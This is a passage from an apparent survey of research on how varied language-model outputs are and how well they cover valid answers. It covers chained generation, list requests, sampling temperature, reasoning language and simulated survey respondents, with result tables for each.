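A model cannot avoid repeating itself when its responses are sampled independently. Le Bronnec and Yokota therefore also tested chained generation, in which the model sees its earlier responses and must produce a different one. They did not tell the model which earlier responses were valid. They ran three chains per prompt at temperature 1.0, with 20 responses per chain for molecule design and five for the other tasks, and compared them with the same number of independent responses. Because later responses in a chain depend on earlier ones, they had to score each chain in its original order and could not average over all groups of k responses.

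| Task | Average change in coverage | Range across eight configurations | Configurations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule design | +16.0% | −22.0% to +46.5% | 6 |
| Evidence search | +8.3% | +3.9% to +13.6% | 8 |
| Bug finding | +0.7% | −2.9% to +5.4% | 4 |
| Diagnosis | −7.9% | −15.4% to +0.6% | 1 |
| Software repair | −11.5% | −30.2% to −0.9% | 0 |

The average for molecule design combines results that differed with and without reasoning. All four models improved by 23% or more when they reasoned before answering, but without reasoning the changes ranged from a 22% loss to a 14% gain.

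In diagnosis, the share of diagnoses that matched the reference list fell from about 22% to 12%. The median case has only eight reference concepts, and a model that has already named the most likely conditions may have to turn to less likely ones. In software repair, the patches worked about as often as before and their text was about as varied, but they changed fewer distinct sets of functions. The request for a "materially different" patch does not require a change in a different place, so the models may have rewritten the same fix. The guidance is clearer in evidence search, because the model can see which passages it has already selected and look for what is missing.

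Other studies have found larger benefits. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, the best model overall reached a diversity coverage of 18.5% when each request asked for one answer, 19.7% for two and 23.8% for a full list. Single answers were better on average, and answers got worse further down the list, but the extra variety more than made up for this.

The prompts and the scoring probably explain much of the difference. The researchers collected 50 answers per prompt, so independent responses had many chances to repeat one another and a list could avoid more repetition. The prompts were also open-ended, and any new answer added its quality score to the total. In VTC-Bench, most chains had only five responses, and a new response added nothing to the score if it failed the test or was not on the reference list.

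Model rankings did not carry over between list requests and single-answer requests. The researchers chose the model that did best on each prompt when asked for a list, then used it to answer single-answer requests. Coverage was 14.7%, below the 18.5% from one fixed model. An evaluator should therefore test models with the kind of request that users will make.

Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared three methods on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K: independent sampling, listing several solutions in one response, and requesting one new solution at a time with the earlier ones in view. This is the result for Qwen3-8B:

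| Method | Solutions per problem | Distinct share of word sequences | Distinct share of calculation steps | Different final answers | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.2 | 44.5% | 34.7% | 1.06 | 93% |
| List | 2.8 | 73.1% | 64.1% | 1.03 | 91% |
| One at a time | 4.9 | 63.4% | 79.8% | 1.03 | 92% |

The two methods that show the model its earlier solutions produced more varied wording and calculations, but no more distinct final answers. This is the right outcome because each problem has only one correct answer.

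The comparison favors the list method because the diversity scores are shares of a total, which tend to fall as a set grows. If every solution were identical, a set of 2.8 solutions would score about 36% and a set of 4.2 about 24%. With Qwen3-8B, requesting solutions one at a time produced more solutions than independent sampling did, so set size does not explain its gains. With Qwen3-14B, however, average accuracy under this method fell from 94% to 73%.

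*SimpleStrat* encourages variety without showing the model its earlier responses. It first has the model suggest questions that divide the possible answers into groups, then directs responses to different groups. The *SimpleStrat* paper reports up to five times as much coverage on CoverageQA.

### Coverage up to 200 responses

For an ambiguous request, the reference list can also be the request's possible meanings. "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office" can ask for employees whose managers work in New York, or for employees who work there and have a manager. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on 100 such requests from a benchmark called Ambrosia, each with two or three valid meanings. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, wrote 200 database queries for each request, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. A query covered a meaning if it returned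 the same data as that meaning's reference query.

| Temperature | Coverage with 25 queries | Coverage with 100 queries | Coverage with 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27.7% | 30.5% | 31.9% |
| 1.0 | 31.1% | 35.6% | 38.4% |
| 1.3 | 32.6% | 38.5% | 41.8% |
| 1.5 | 30.0% | 36.1% | 39.1% |

At temperature 1.3, each doubling from 25 to 200 queries added about 3 points of coverage. Each new meaning therefore takes more and more queries to find, but these data show no sign of an upper limit.

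The best temperature was 1.3 at every set size, so more variety does not always help. At 1.5, many queries were long and broken, and only 0.5% of the longest fifth ran. A temperature of 1.5 still overtook 1.0 between 25 and 100 queries, because failures matter less in a larger set.

At temperature 1.3, 77% of the sets of 200 responses contained at least one valid meaning, which is all that pass@k requires, but only 9% contained all of them. The strict check lowers both figures because a sensible query that returns an extra column would not match the reference.

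A user would not read 200 queries, so the paper's main method selects a small group that are individually probable and unlike each other. The best version chose three queries that covered 25.1% of the meanings, compared with 23.3% for three independent queries, but the share of selected queries that were correct fell from 39% to 32%. This version still covered only about half as many meanings as the pools it chose from.

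Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, got models to reason in a chosen language by starting their reasoning with a short phrase in it, then told them to give the final answer in English. With 15 responses to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 4.3 different answers per prompt when it reasoned in English, 5.4 when it reasoned in one other language, and 6.6 when it used 15 languages once each. Reasoning in other languages lowered the average quality score by about one point out of 100.

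They then increased the number of responses to 200, choosing a language at random for each response from the roughly 100 that the model supports. Random choice keeps the responses independent, so the usual formula still gives the expected number of different answers, using each answer's probability averaged over the languages. Under every method, additional responses produced fewer and fewer new answers, but the decline was much smaller with mixed languages, and the lead of mixed languages was still widening at 200 responses.

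Xu and Zhang interpret the flattening curves as evidence that the model's variety is limited, but a classifier that sometimes merges different answers could produce the same shape. The same errors affect both methods, so they are less likely to explain why mixed languages lead. The curves show the number of distinct answers, and coverage can't be calculated from them because nobody knows how many valid answers the prompts have.

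### Covering a population of people

Some researchers and companies simulate survey respondents by having a language model answer a questionnaire as many imaginary people, each with a given age, sex and other traits. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) examined whether the simulated people cover the range of real ones. They used 100 questions from each of two American surveys and treated each respondent's 100 answers as a single point.

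Two people almost never give the same 100 answers, so exact matches would be useless. Kumagae and Kaneko instead measure how far each real respondent is from the nearest simulated one:

respondent coverage gap = 95th percentile of the distance from a real respondent to the nearest simulated one / 95th percentile of the distance from a real respondent to the nearest other real one

A value of 1 means the simulated respondents are as close to the real ones as another sample of real people would be. In the main tests, each comparison used 100 real and 100 simulated respondents with the same characteristics. Replacing the simulated group with 100 other real people gave average values of 1.001 and 1.000.

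All six language models left larger gaps than a baseline that drew each answer independently from the real distribution for that question. The models' gaps ranged from 1.20 to 1.28 on one survey and from 1.28 to 1.37 on the other, compared with 1.16 and 1.25 for the baseline. Some models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, produced typical respondents and missed unusual ones. On the election survey, others produced combinations of answers that were far from any real respondent's.

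The groups must be equal in size because the distance to the nearest simulated person can only shrink as more are added. Kumagae and Kaneko measured this effect on a subset of the data by keeping 100 real respondents and increasing the number of simulated ones.

| Source of simulated respondents | 100 simulated | 1,000 simulated | 10,000 simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.271 | 1.193 | 1.130 |
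| Gemma 4 12B | 1.204 | 1.141 | 1.094 |
| Independent answers to each question | 1.161 | 1.074 | 1.003 |
| Statistical model of pairs of questions | 1.041 | 0.931 | 0.847 |

With 10,000 simulated people, the baseline of independent answers appears to cover the population as well as real people do, although it ignores every connection between answers. The statistical model appears to do even better than real people, but this is because of the larger number of simulated people. With groups of equal size, its score was still above 1, even though the researchers had fitted it to the same respondents they used for scoring.

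The gap shrinks slowly as the simulated group grows because there are so many possible combinations of 100 answers. Using ten times as many simulated people reduced it by 4% to 11%. Extending this trend, Kumagae and Kaneko estimate that the three open-weight models they tested at this scale would need roughly 500,000 to 700,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones to bring the gap down to 1. The actual number is probably higher, because the improvement was already slowing between 1,000 and 10,000 simulated people.
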